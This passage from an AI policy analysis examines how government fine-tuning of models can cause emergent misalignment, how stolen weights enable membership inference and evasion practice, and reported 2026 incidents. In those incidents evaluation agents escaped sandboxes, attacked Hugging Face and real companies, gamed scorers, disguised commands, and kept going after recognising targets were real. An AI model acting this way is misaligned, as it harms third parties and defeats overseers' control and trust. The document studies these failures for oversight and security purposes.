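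The researchers chose the eight questions partly because they produced interesting answers, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to about 6% on a broader set. The effect was also weaker in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, at around 5% on the main questions. But the version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models, so newer models are not necessarily less vulnerable.

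There is also evidence that the damage can be repaired with fairly little further training. Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its behaviour. They also found internal activity patterns associated with the misalignment, which could help developers detect it. But they already knew their models were misaligned, whereas an agency that tests a model only on its intended task may never discover the problem.

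None of these experiments used intelligence reports, and no one has published an equivalent test on classified data. Military material could be harmless, because reports that clearly describe lawful work may resemble the security-class examples more than the ones with concealed flaws. But the material could also contain many examples of deception and violence presented as good practice, with little of the context an officer would take for granted. The experiments give an agency good reason to test for side effects, but it cannot use them to predict what it will find.

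The results are also unusually hard for the military to judge, because it may want Sextant to answer questions about targets that a commercial model would refuse. Some loss of restraint may therefore be the purpose of the tuning. Testers have to separate that intended loss from unintended changes, such as the model starting to help any user make a poison. To do that, they must test the model both before and after tuning, and include subjects that the mission does not require.

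### Two sums

The amount of computation in a tuning run gives almost no warning of such changes. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, and the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token then counts only the "active" ones. Suppose the Pentagon tunes a model with 100 billion active weights on 10 billion tokens, which is several million long reports:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹⁰) = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

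That is 0.006% of 10²⁶, the threshold in several of the civilian laws. It is also only about 6% of 10²³, the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological data, so neither threshold would cover the Pentagon's run.

Now suppose the Pentagon trains a model from the start with 10²⁶ operations. It has 50,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ a second, so the run takes

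10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days.

The same machines could do the computation for the tuning run in five minutes. More realistically, a team might use 64 chips, which fit in eight ordinary AI servers, and finish in just under three days.

A compute rule would therefore catch the large run well before it produced a finished model, because it is hard to hide 50,000 chips running for two months from the officials who pay for the electricity. The same rule would miss the tuning run if it counted each run separately. Lowering the threshold to 10²¹ would catch the tuning run, but it would also catch a huge number of harmless projects, many of them in civilian companies and universities.

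A rule could instead add the compute used for tuning to the compute the original developer used. The tuned model would then exceed the threshold whenever the original did, but officials could not tell from the extra 0.006% whether tuning had made the model more dangerous. In practice, the rule would cover every altered copy of a large model, so it would amount to a development rule that uses compute to decide which models count.

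Some kinds of tuning take much more computation, such as the long programmes of reinforcement learning that companies now run, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. If an agency did this at a company's scale, the training might trigger a compute rule. The calculation above covers the method that needs less computation, which is also the one an agency could most easily use without attracting attention.

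### Government-owned computing

The Pentagon has asked Congress for enough money to make the larger run possible. Its request for the 2027 financial year includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) describes the main component, a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal" initiative to buy AI supercomputers and chips and to support secure data centres. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, in *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, read the budget documents as dividing the $46 billion into $29.5 billion for supercomputers and chips, $12.3 billion for data centres and $4.2 billion for related equipment. The first figure matches Edwards's, but the other two lack independent confirmation.

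If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the servers and networking, the 50,000 chips in the second calculation would cost $2.5 billion, about a twelfth of the AI Arsenal request. But the request does not show that the Pentagon intends to train a frontier model. Answering questions from three million staff also takes a great many chips, as do simulations and the analysis of drone video. The same hardware can serve all these purposes, so a budget line for computing provides little information about development.

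Congress has not provided the $46 billion and seems unlikely to provide it in the form requested. The administration put it in a separate $350 billion package that would pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve certain spending by a simple majority. By mid-October, the House had passed a budget resolution allowing only $60 billion for defence, mostly for munitions and the cost of current conflicts, and the Senate had made no progress, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) called the prospects "tenuous", noting that leading Republican appropriators objected to the method and that the midterm elections could change which party controls Congress.

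The Senate Appropriations Committee has moved nearly $69 billion of the package into its regular defence bill, but that sum cannot include most of the AI money. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence programme and $5.7 billion for F-35 aircraft among the items the administration had wanted to fund separately. These total $55.7 billion, leaving about $13 billion for everything else, including drones.

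The committee objected to how the administration had divided its request. It argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that core defence programmes need steady annual funding, and complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. A data centre is closer to a one-off purchase than a supply of missiles is, so the argument applies less strongly to the building than to the chips inside, which need replacing every few years.

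Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that the White House's $87.6 billion emergency request in June contained no dedicated funding even for the ordinary AI software that its new directives called for. The military mostly buys such software from the same accounts that pay for military training and maintenance, and the war with Iran has drained them. Lackey acknowledges that his company sells military planning software, which gives him an interest in the issue, but the pressure on those accounts is real. For the next year or so, limited budgets will probably favour buying and tuning models over training them from scratch, and tuning is cheap enough to continue almost regardless of what Congress decides.

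The Energy Department is a more likely place for the government to train its own large models, because its national laboratories already run some of the world's fastest computers. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the department to combine that computing power with federal scientific data and train "scientific foundation models", broad models of fields such as materials or biology. NSPM-11 then told the energy secretary to use the mission to develop national-security uses of AI. The memorandum did not specify whether this meant training new models, and a model of materials may have little in common with a frontier language model. But a model trained on biological data could be dangerous even if its training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

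### What NSPM-11 requires before a training run

Under NSPM-11, training a model is an ordinary option for agencies when a commercial product does not meet their needs. The White House did not limit the size of these models or say which agencies have the expertise to train them.

The White House treats computing power mainly as something that agencies lack. The officials writing the computing roadmap must plan "adequate access" for every part of the national security establishment. The roadmap should include highly secure facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", as well as a test range for national security uses of AI. The White House did not ask them to record which agencies carry out large training runs, or to set a size above which a run needs approval. The test range depends on funding from Congress, so agencies may be able to tune models long before they have a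 dedicated place to test them.

The memorandum does require testing, and some of the definitions behind that requirement are broader than one might expect. Robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", and controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. An official who followed those definitions would test a tuned model on more than its assigned task.

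The assurance pillar's weakness is its timing. It applies to "all AI technologies adopted", and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the fact sheet on the memorandum, refers to "fielded systems". Agencies have to show that adopted systems "are designed to be" reliable and controllable, which may require them to examine how a developer built the model, but they can do that after training ends. The duty might not cover a model that a research team trains and stores but never adopts.

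Suppose the team behind Sextant plans to start tuning on Monday. It has the classified reports, an open-weight model and 64 chips. The bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance already apply, because they cover development, and so do the ordinary rules for handling secrets. But nothing in the published text of NSPM-11 requires the team to do the following before it begins:

- tell anyone outside the programme about the run, or get approval for it;
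- estimate the computation involved or the abilities that the model might gain;
- have an independent reviewer examine the training data;
- test the original model's refusals and dangerous abilities, to allow a comparison afterwards;
- decide what results would make it stop;
- name an officer who is responsible for the run, as distinct from the eventual use.

The last gap is partial, because agency heads remain generally accountable for keeping AI lawful. A good team might also do all of these things without being ordered to. Unpublished documents, including the classified annex, the overdue governance policy and the AI risk management strategy, may also require some of them.

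A practical rule would require one approval for a project and its data, then tests before the team hands any version of the model to someone else. Requiring a senior official to approve every run would be a mistake, because a team may tune a model dozens of times in a week to compare settings, and most versions will never leave its own machines.

That handover is especially important because NSPM-11 encourages agencies to share what they make, partly through planned model exchanges meant to work across separate secure networks. An office could download Sextant for a purpose that the engineers who tuned it never considered. Those engineers may have tested it thoroughly for summarising reports, and the new office may assume that those tests are enough. If tuning has changed how Sextant behaves on other tasks, the new office may not discover this until it uses the model.

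## Protecting the weights of government-tuned models

Every office that downloads Sextant, the hypothetical model tuned on classified reports, creates another copy that a spy could steal. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, examined this danger for private companies in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report called the weights a company's "crown jewels" and warned that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Theft of a government-tuned model may do even more damage, because the thief could also recover secrets from its training data and use the copy to practise deceiving the military's system.

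### What a thief gains

A thief who has the weights can run the model without its filters or logs, and can tune away any remaining refusals. How much capability the thief gains depends on the model the Pentagon started with. Sextant began as an open-weight model, so the thief could have gotten most of its abilities by legally downloading the original. If the Pentagon had tuned a secret commercial model instead, the Pentagon's copy would contain the company's most valuable work. The company's own security would not be enough to protect that work, since a thief could go after whichever copy was easier to reach.

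The classified facts are harder to extract. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the passages it trained on, and someone who holds both Sextant and the public original can measure the change. Suppose a foreign officer wants to know whether the Americans have noticed a secret arms shipment through a certain port. He writes a 20-token sentence saying that they have. The original model gives each token a typical probability of 0.2, while Sextant gives 0.5. The whole sentence is then

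(0.5 ÷ 0.2)²⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁷

times more probable under Sextant. Some of that increase comes from Sextant having learned the general style of intelligence reports, so the officer tries the same sentence with fifty other ports and looks for one that stands out.

This test is a form of membership inference, which estimates whether particular material was in the training data. The officer could also try training-data extraction by typing the opening of a report and letting Sextant continue it. According to TechInformed, guidance from the NSA and allied agencies lists both as risks. Neither method is dependable. Models tend to reproduce passages that appeared many times in training better than those that appeared once, and they generate plausible but false details. But intelligence services are used to working with unreliable sources, and a hint about where to look can be valuable.

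A stolen copy also lets an enemy practice evading the model. If analysts use Sextant to pick out suspicious cargo, a smuggler normally has to guess what will attract attention. With the weights, he can test thousands of false manifests overnight, without the Pentagon seeing the queries, and keep the ones Sextant ranks as harmless. He can also calculate how each change of wording shifts the ranking, which is much faster than trial and error.

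### Theft, tampering, imitation and leakage

Stealing a model means copying its weights, and a 140-gigabyte model takes about 19 minutes to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the network limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same copy takes 13 days, which gives defenders time to notice. This limit protects tuned models less well, because many teams leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on file that adjusts them. If the original model is public, a thief needs only the add-on. An add-on with 200 million numbers takes up 400 megabytes and can be copied at the limited speed in under an hour.

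An attacker could tamper with a model by slipping false reports into its training data, altering its weights directly, or hiding malicious code in its file so that the code runs when a computer loads the model. Digital signatures can show whether anyone has changed a file since an official signed it, but not whether the training data was clean. A poisoned Sextant might pass every test and misbehave only when its input contained a particular phrase, like the model in the flawed-code experiment that gave misaligned answers only when a tag was present.

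An attacker can imitate a model without access to its weights by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Outsiders cannot query a model on an isolated network, so distillation mainly threatens commercial models. It still matters to the Pentagon, because a rival who imitates the commercial version of a model gets an approximation of whatever the Pentagon's tuned copy inherited from it.

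A tuned model can leak secrets without being attacked. A security clearance allows a person to be trusted with secrets up to a certain level, but they should see a particular secret only if their job requires it. Unlike a search tool, a tuned model cannot enforce this rule document by document. An analyst who asks Sextant an innocent question about shipping might receive details of an informant in an unrelated programme. The safest remedy is to limit access to people who may see everything in the training data, but fewer people qualify as the data grows. Tuning a separate version for each programme avoids that problem but creates many more sets of weights to guard.

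### Protection that follows the information

Some US rules cover model weights. Cybersecurity rules are the largest exception to the general pattern of regulating use, because most of them apply as soon as sensitive information enters a computer system.

If the reports used to tune Sextant are secret, the weights are presumably secret too, and anyone who holds them must follow the rules on clearances, storage and encryption. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, also allows officials to classify information about technology and the capabilities of systems if disclosure could damage national security. Officials could use that power to protect a dangerous government model tuned on unclassified data. But they would first have to recognise the danger, and no published rule requires a capability test that would reveal it.

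The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), issued a week after NSPM-11, governs the cybersecurity of national security systems. It makes the relevant NIST standards the minimum unless the Committee on National Security Systems provides otherwise. The NSA director's emergency directives can also cover systems that contractors run for an agency. The memorandum orders new thresholds for reporting security incidents, and these could cover the theft of model weights. However, it mentions AI only where it coordinates a report on cloud services with NSPM-11's computing roadmap.

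NSPM-12 also requires each agency to keep a yearly inventory of its national security systems. A network that holds thirty tuned models might appear as a single system, so an agency could comply fully without knowing how many copies of Sextant exist.

NIST has been preparing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The profile is closer to guidance than to a mandatory standard, so NSPM-12 by itself probably would not make it binding.

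### The Pentagon's guide and two sections of law

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) gives more specific advice. It covers AI from acquisition and development through disposal, including systems that contractors operate. It recommends a secure catalogue where staff can find models and fine-tune them for new tasks, and warns of poisoned data, reverse engineering and attacks that infer what was in the training set. When staff retire a system, they are supposed to account for the model's weights as well as its data.

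The guide is advice, however, and teams choose which of its recommendations are appropriate and feasible. Binding cybersecurity policy requires a senior official to authorise the system that hosts a model. The model needs an assessment but not its own authorisation, and adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require" a new authorisation. If a team replaced a weak model with a much more capable one on the same servers, the official could require a new authorisation decision but would not have to. The guide bases protection on the system's mission and the information it handles, so how a model is used also affects how it is protected. The guide also relies on an older process for managing cyber risk. A Department of War announcement describes a newer process that emphasises automation and continuous monitoring.

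Congress went further in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a Pentagon-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must cover the whole life cycle of AI systems and address data leakage, tampering and "model extraction", a term that can include imitating a model through its outputs. The Pentagon owed the armed services committees a review of its practices by 31 August. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* called that deadline unusually well timed. The law does not require the Pentagon to publish the policy or the review.

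The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is the clearest evidence that the rules cover weights. It requires a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of AI that the Pentagon acquires, and its definition includes "numerical parameters (including model weights)", training data and development methods. Protection must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk if someone steals or tampers with the technology. The framework must prioritize the most capable systems and address insider threats.

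Sections 1512 and 1513 are easy to confuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, for example, lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under Section 1512, but the statute puts them in Section 1513.

Section 1513 applies most clearly when a contractor tunes Sextant. It is less clear whether the section applies when Pentagon staff download an open-weight model and tune it themselves. "Acquired" could include a free download, and another clause requires the framework to cover the security of the department's AI systems generally. But the Pentagon is to impose the requirements through procurement rules, and tuning by its own staff involves no contract. Neither section covers agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA and the Energy Department.

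The framework also has no deadline. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that Congress asked only for a progress report by 16 June. It adds that the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the contractor scheme the framework is meant to build on, took years to finish. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Plans, Cites Concerns With Compliance ‘Burdens’* reports that the Pentagon has since suspended the scheme's next phase, which included outside audits, because of the cost to small firms. Contractors must still assess themselves. Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC*, a later guide for contractors, described the AI framework as still under development.

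The suspension matters less for classified work, because the scheme covers unclassified information on contractors' networks and classified facilities have separate rules. There is also some reason to expect the Pentagon to finish the framework. Lawfare identifies AI cybersecurity as a safety issue on which the department and Congress seem to agree.

Some members of Congress want to make reporting stolen weights mandatory. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would require contractors that supply frontier models to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering a theft, including the theft of models they had fine-tuned. The Pentagon would have seven days to notify the armed services committees, even if its own staff discovered the incident, so Congress would also learn of thefts of models tuned entirely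 inside the Pentagon. A draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act from the House Armed Services Committee also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### The security clauses of NSPM-11

The White House definition of AI security includes keeping models confidential, which must include protecting their weights. Although the word "weights" does not appear in NSPM-11, an official could not reasonably claim that they fall outside the definition.

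The assurance pillar makes part of this definition a duty by requiring agencies to take "rigorous security and functionality measures" to assure appropriate confidentiality. Its rule against outsiders altering or disabling a system does not cover theft, because copying a model leaves the original working as before.

Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as directing agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. That fairly describes its aim, but the main clause on private laboratories orders partnerships only with "willing" companies. Agencies may share intelligence with those companies, help vet their staff, test their defences and work on data-centre security. The clause mentions "malicious distillation attacks". It covers America's "most cutting-edge" AI, so protection depends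 partly on capability, but it would not protect a copy that the Pentagon tunes on its own machines.

The baseline security practices that were due on 3 October could fill this gap. The White House wants them to protect "America's most critical AI systems", which might mean the most capable models or the ones that important missions depend on. NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", which includes responding to data loss, but never uses the term again. The drafters may have intended it for later guidance.

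| Rule | Names weights? | Does protection rise with capability? | Does it cover a tuned copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | No | Only if an official decides to classify on that basis | Yes, if the training data is classified |
| NSPM-12 | No | No; agencies protect systems and information | Yes, on a national security system |
| Pentagon tailoring guide | Yes, at disposal | Not directly; mission and information set the level | Yes, but as advice |
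| Section 1512 | No, but it covers extraction and tampering | No | Yes, within the Pentagon |
| Section 1513 | Yes | Yes | Yes for contractors; unclear for in-house work |
| NSPM-11, assurance pillar | No | No | Yes, once an agency adopts the model |
| NSPM-11, partnerships | No | Yes, in choosing what to protect | Not a copy held only by the government |
| NSPM-11, baseline practices | Unknown | Possibly | Probably |

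Only Section 1513 clearly does all three for any tuned model, and the framework for implementing it is unfinished. The other rules protect Sextant mainly because it contains secrets or sits on a sensitive network. They would give a powerful model tuned on harmless data less protection than a weak model tuned on secret reports, unless officials intervened.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report offers a more direct way to match protection to the attacker. It defines five security levels according to the strongest attack that a system could probably resist:

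- level 1: amateurs;
- level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets;
- level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders;
- level 4: routine operations by the most capable states;
- level 5: the top-priority operations of those states.

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of a report co-written by the security company's chief executive, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a system at level 5 should stay secure even when it is "the priority target of a nation state cyber effort".

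The levels remain in use, but newer work has developed them in two directions. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of a standard for reaching level 5. They argue that frontier AI needs data-centre standards that are designed for its particular uses, that operators can update, and that let researchers keep working productively. In July, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapted the approach to the techniques behind AI, identifying 44 attack routes and proposing five further levels. Such techniques are harder to guard than a file because someone can pass them on in a short conversation. For example, an engineer who remembers which data made Sextant easier to fool could tell someone outside, even if the building's network security were perfect.

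Thiergart and colleagues start from the needs of AI data centres, while Congress, in Section 1513, starts from the military's existing security. The section's strictest requirements for contractors must offer protection "similar to" that of national security systems. Any extra requirements should work for Pentagon software generally where feasible, with special components for highly capable AI. Congress's approach is cheaper and easier to enforce, but the protection can only be as strong as that of the existing systems.

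IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to reach the highest level, warns that AI will increasingly help less well-funded attackers. A network that meets level 4 today could therefore fall below it without anyone changing its defences. None of NSPM-11, NSPM-12 and the two sections of the defence act adopts RAND's scale.

### How far a classified network is enough

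A defender of the present rules would say that Sextant is already in one of the safest places available. Classified networks have no ordinary connection to the internet, guards control the buildings, and the government investigates staff before giving them access. The networks' designers expected attacks by Russian and Chinese intelligence. Few private companies can match this security, so a copy of a commercial model on a classified network may well be better protected than the original. Separate rules for weights could also slow work and duplicate ones that staff already understand.

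This argument is good for outsiders but much weaker for people who already have access. In 2016, Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, copied hacking tools from a restricted network and gave them to WikiLeaks. An internal review, which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Even the lower figure is larger than a 70-billion-weight model. According to the review, staff had shared administrator passwords and the network had no effective controls on removable drives. The CIA discovered the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later, so it might not have noticed a theft by a foreign spy, who would have had no reason to make it public.

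By RAND's measure, a network can therefore be strong against outside attacks by a foreign state and still fail at level 3 because of an insider. Schulte's case shows that classification alone does not stop an employee from copying a large file, though agencies have tightened their controls since 2016 and the case does not show that every classified network is equally weak. To protect weights, agencies need more specific measures, such as requiring two people to approve any export and keeping the file on machines that return answers but do not allow copying.

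Contractors increase the number of people with access. If companies train their models on classified data, each project will need people who understand the company's model and people cleared to handle that data. Even if company staff rarely saw the data, someone would have to repair the servers and move the finished weights, and that person could steal the weights without reading the data.

NSPM-11's model exchanges may increase the risk most, because offices could use them to make many more copies. Suppose each copy of Sextant has a 0.5% chance of theft in a year, and the chances are independent. For one copy over five years, the total risk is about 2.5%. For 20 copies, it is

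1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The 0.5% figure is only an illustration, and real copies would share administrators and software, so one failure could expose several at once. But the calculation shows how quickly a small risk grows when many offices keep their own copies. An exchange could also spread tampering, since a poisoned model in a trusted catalogue would reach everyone who downloaded it.

Moving a model between networks is also difficult. NSPM-12 directs the NSA to set requirements for the equipment that separates networks of different sensitivity. This equipment can search a document for forbidden words or remove a paragraph, but it cannot reliably find an informant's name in billions of weights. A cautious agency would have to treat the whole model as equal in secrecy to the most sensitive report in its training data, and keep it off any network with a lower classification.

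The White House did not say whether offices should download models from the exchanges or use them remotely. Remote use would better protect the models from theft. The NSA could keep Sextant in a few closely guarded centres, record every query, and withdraw the model everywhere if it found a fault. But a central model would make it easier for cleared people to obtain secrets they had no need to know, unless the exchange checked each user's need to know against the training data. The officials designing the exchanges will have to choose between the two before offices download any models, because they cannot reliably recall a copy once it is off the network.

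## Loss of control before any approved use

Clearances, encryption and guarded buildings protect a model from people who want to steal or alter it. They are less useful when the model itself takes unrequested actions on a network. This happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, with models still being trained or tested.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts found that AI had become better at operating autonomously, which makes it harder for people to step in and limit damage.

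That definition describes an extreme case, and none of the 2026 incidents described here meets it. A lower threshold is more useful for writing rules. Under this threshold, loss of control occurs when a system acts outside anyone's effective direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. An episode can meet this threshold even if staff regain control after a weekend.

Other failures can look like loss of control. If Sextant misreads a date and puts a ship in the wrong port, that is a malfunction, and an analyst who notices can discard the answer. If an employee uses Sextant to track a former girlfriend, that is misuse, because the model is doing what its user wants. If Sextant correctly warns that civilians are present and a commander orders an unlawful strike anyway, the commander is at fault. If Sextant were asked to find missing shipping records, broke into a database it had no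 permission to use, and kept going after the engineers thought they had stopped it, that would be loss of control.

The categories overlap, and Computer Weekly's account of the international report discusses loss of control alongside malfunction. The distinction still matters for rules because bans on particular uses address misuse and command responsibility addresses bad decisions, but neither necessarily requires anyone to monitor a model that has no assigned use yet.

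### What human oversight takes for granted

The 2024 framework required agencies to train operators, test each high-impact system for its intended purpose, and monitor it in service. NSPM-11 relies more heavily on commanders, who are accountable for lawful use. Both approaches work best when someone knows what task the system is doing, can judge the result, and has time to act. A translation tool usually meets these conditions, because an analyst who knows the language can discard a bad translation before anyone relies on it.

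Agents are harder to oversee. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop. The model issues a command, such as opening a file, the program returns the result, and the model chooses its next command. This can continue for hours without a person involved. Suppose the team testing Sextant asks it one evening to explain a gap in a port's shipping records. At one command every five seconds, it would issue about 4,000 commands in five and a half hours.

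The engineers know what task they gave Sextant, but they know little about the steps it will take. If one database is locked while Sextant is trying to explain the gap, it might report the problem, use other records, or look for a password. An assessment of the intended purpose would cover the shipping analysis but could easily miss the search for a password.

The result may not help them either, since Sextant's explanation could be correct no matter how it obtained the records. To find out how it obtained them, the engineers would have to read the log, and the log would have to be accurate. At ten seconds per command, reading it takes 11 hours, twice as long as the run itself, so a single reader falls further behind while the agent keeps working.

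Companies therefore use other software to watch agents and alert staff. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had designed new monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Sextant would issue another 720 commands in that hour.

People can control an agent without reading everything it does if it cannot reach anything important. They can withhold passwords, cut off its internet access, and run it in an isolated computing environment called a sandbox. This is probably the best answer to all these difficulties, and OpenAI was relying on it in July.

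### The attack on Hugging Face

Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how well the model can attack software. In one of its tests, ExploitGym, agents are given programs with known flaws and must turn the flaws into working attacks. OpenAI said in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test in sandboxes, with certain safeguards disabled to measure the models' full capabilities. Much of the activity that followed came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved.

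The trouble began well before the attack:

- **May.** During training runs, agents that could not find the files they needed began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software. By 26 May, some had reached the internet.
- **26–27 June.** Agents under evaluation gained administrator rights over the server. A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
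- **4–7 July.** The server failed under the agents' activity. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it had found, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.
- **8 July.** Agents found a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet.
- **11–13 July.** Agents broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.
- **16–20 July.** Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received a separate alert on 19 July and connected the two the next day.

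The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not at first understand how important the agents' messages were.

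OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to fool the program that scored their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal answers, and some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

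The investigation also shows how hard it is to judge agents by their records. At ten seconds each, 70,000 messages would take one person nearly five working weeks to read. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. In about 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated, the agents had successfully disguised commands, although only on a small scale. The agents did this because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers.

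The investigators took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their data did not capture all the activity, but they are still a better source on the agents' behaviour than OpenAI alone.

OpenAI did not plan to release the main model, which is the most awkward fact for a use-based rule. If an agency had been running the same research, a rule that took effect when the agency approved a use might never have applied.

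### Anthropic's disclosures

The attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs from its own cyber tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, a model had broken into real systems, the company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). The six runs involved three models and three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

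Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and an outside testing company had misunderstood each other about the setup, and the connection was open. The models responded differently:

- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database of several hundred rows. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.
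- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 had considered that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then reasoned that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

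Anthropic initially considered this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. That view was reasonable given the false instructions, but it did not explain why Opus 4.7 continued. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two alignment problems. The models may have interpreted evidence in ways that preserved their belief in the simulation, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

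Anthropic suspects that flaws in training contributed to the April incidents. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn a high score by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave nearly as badly. The experiment suggests that mistakes in setting up training can affect a model's behavior well beyond the original task, but it does not prove what caused the April incidents.

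Human review had not caught all these mistakes. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks. In some cases, reviewers had wrongly dismissed the automated warnings.

### The September training run

By September, OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its defences. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised better monitoring, alignment and containment "across all stages of the training process". But on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the internet restrictions.

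The agent was supposed to find information about the writer of a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), its searches failed, so it tested the network and found a gap that let it question a public chatbot. It asked about the capital of France, got the right answer, and sent 18 more messages. OpenAI said the training already penalised this behaviour correctly, so faulty rewards alone do not explain the incident.

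Monitoring worked fairly well at first. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an alert came about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run, which was expected to stop automatically, did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitors had underrated the severity of some of them.

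| Incident | Stage | When it began | When the company recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Evaluation | 11 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Evaluation | April for the earliest | 24 July |
| OpenAI's search agent | Training | 20 September | Within about 20 minutes, but the run continued for some two and a half hours |

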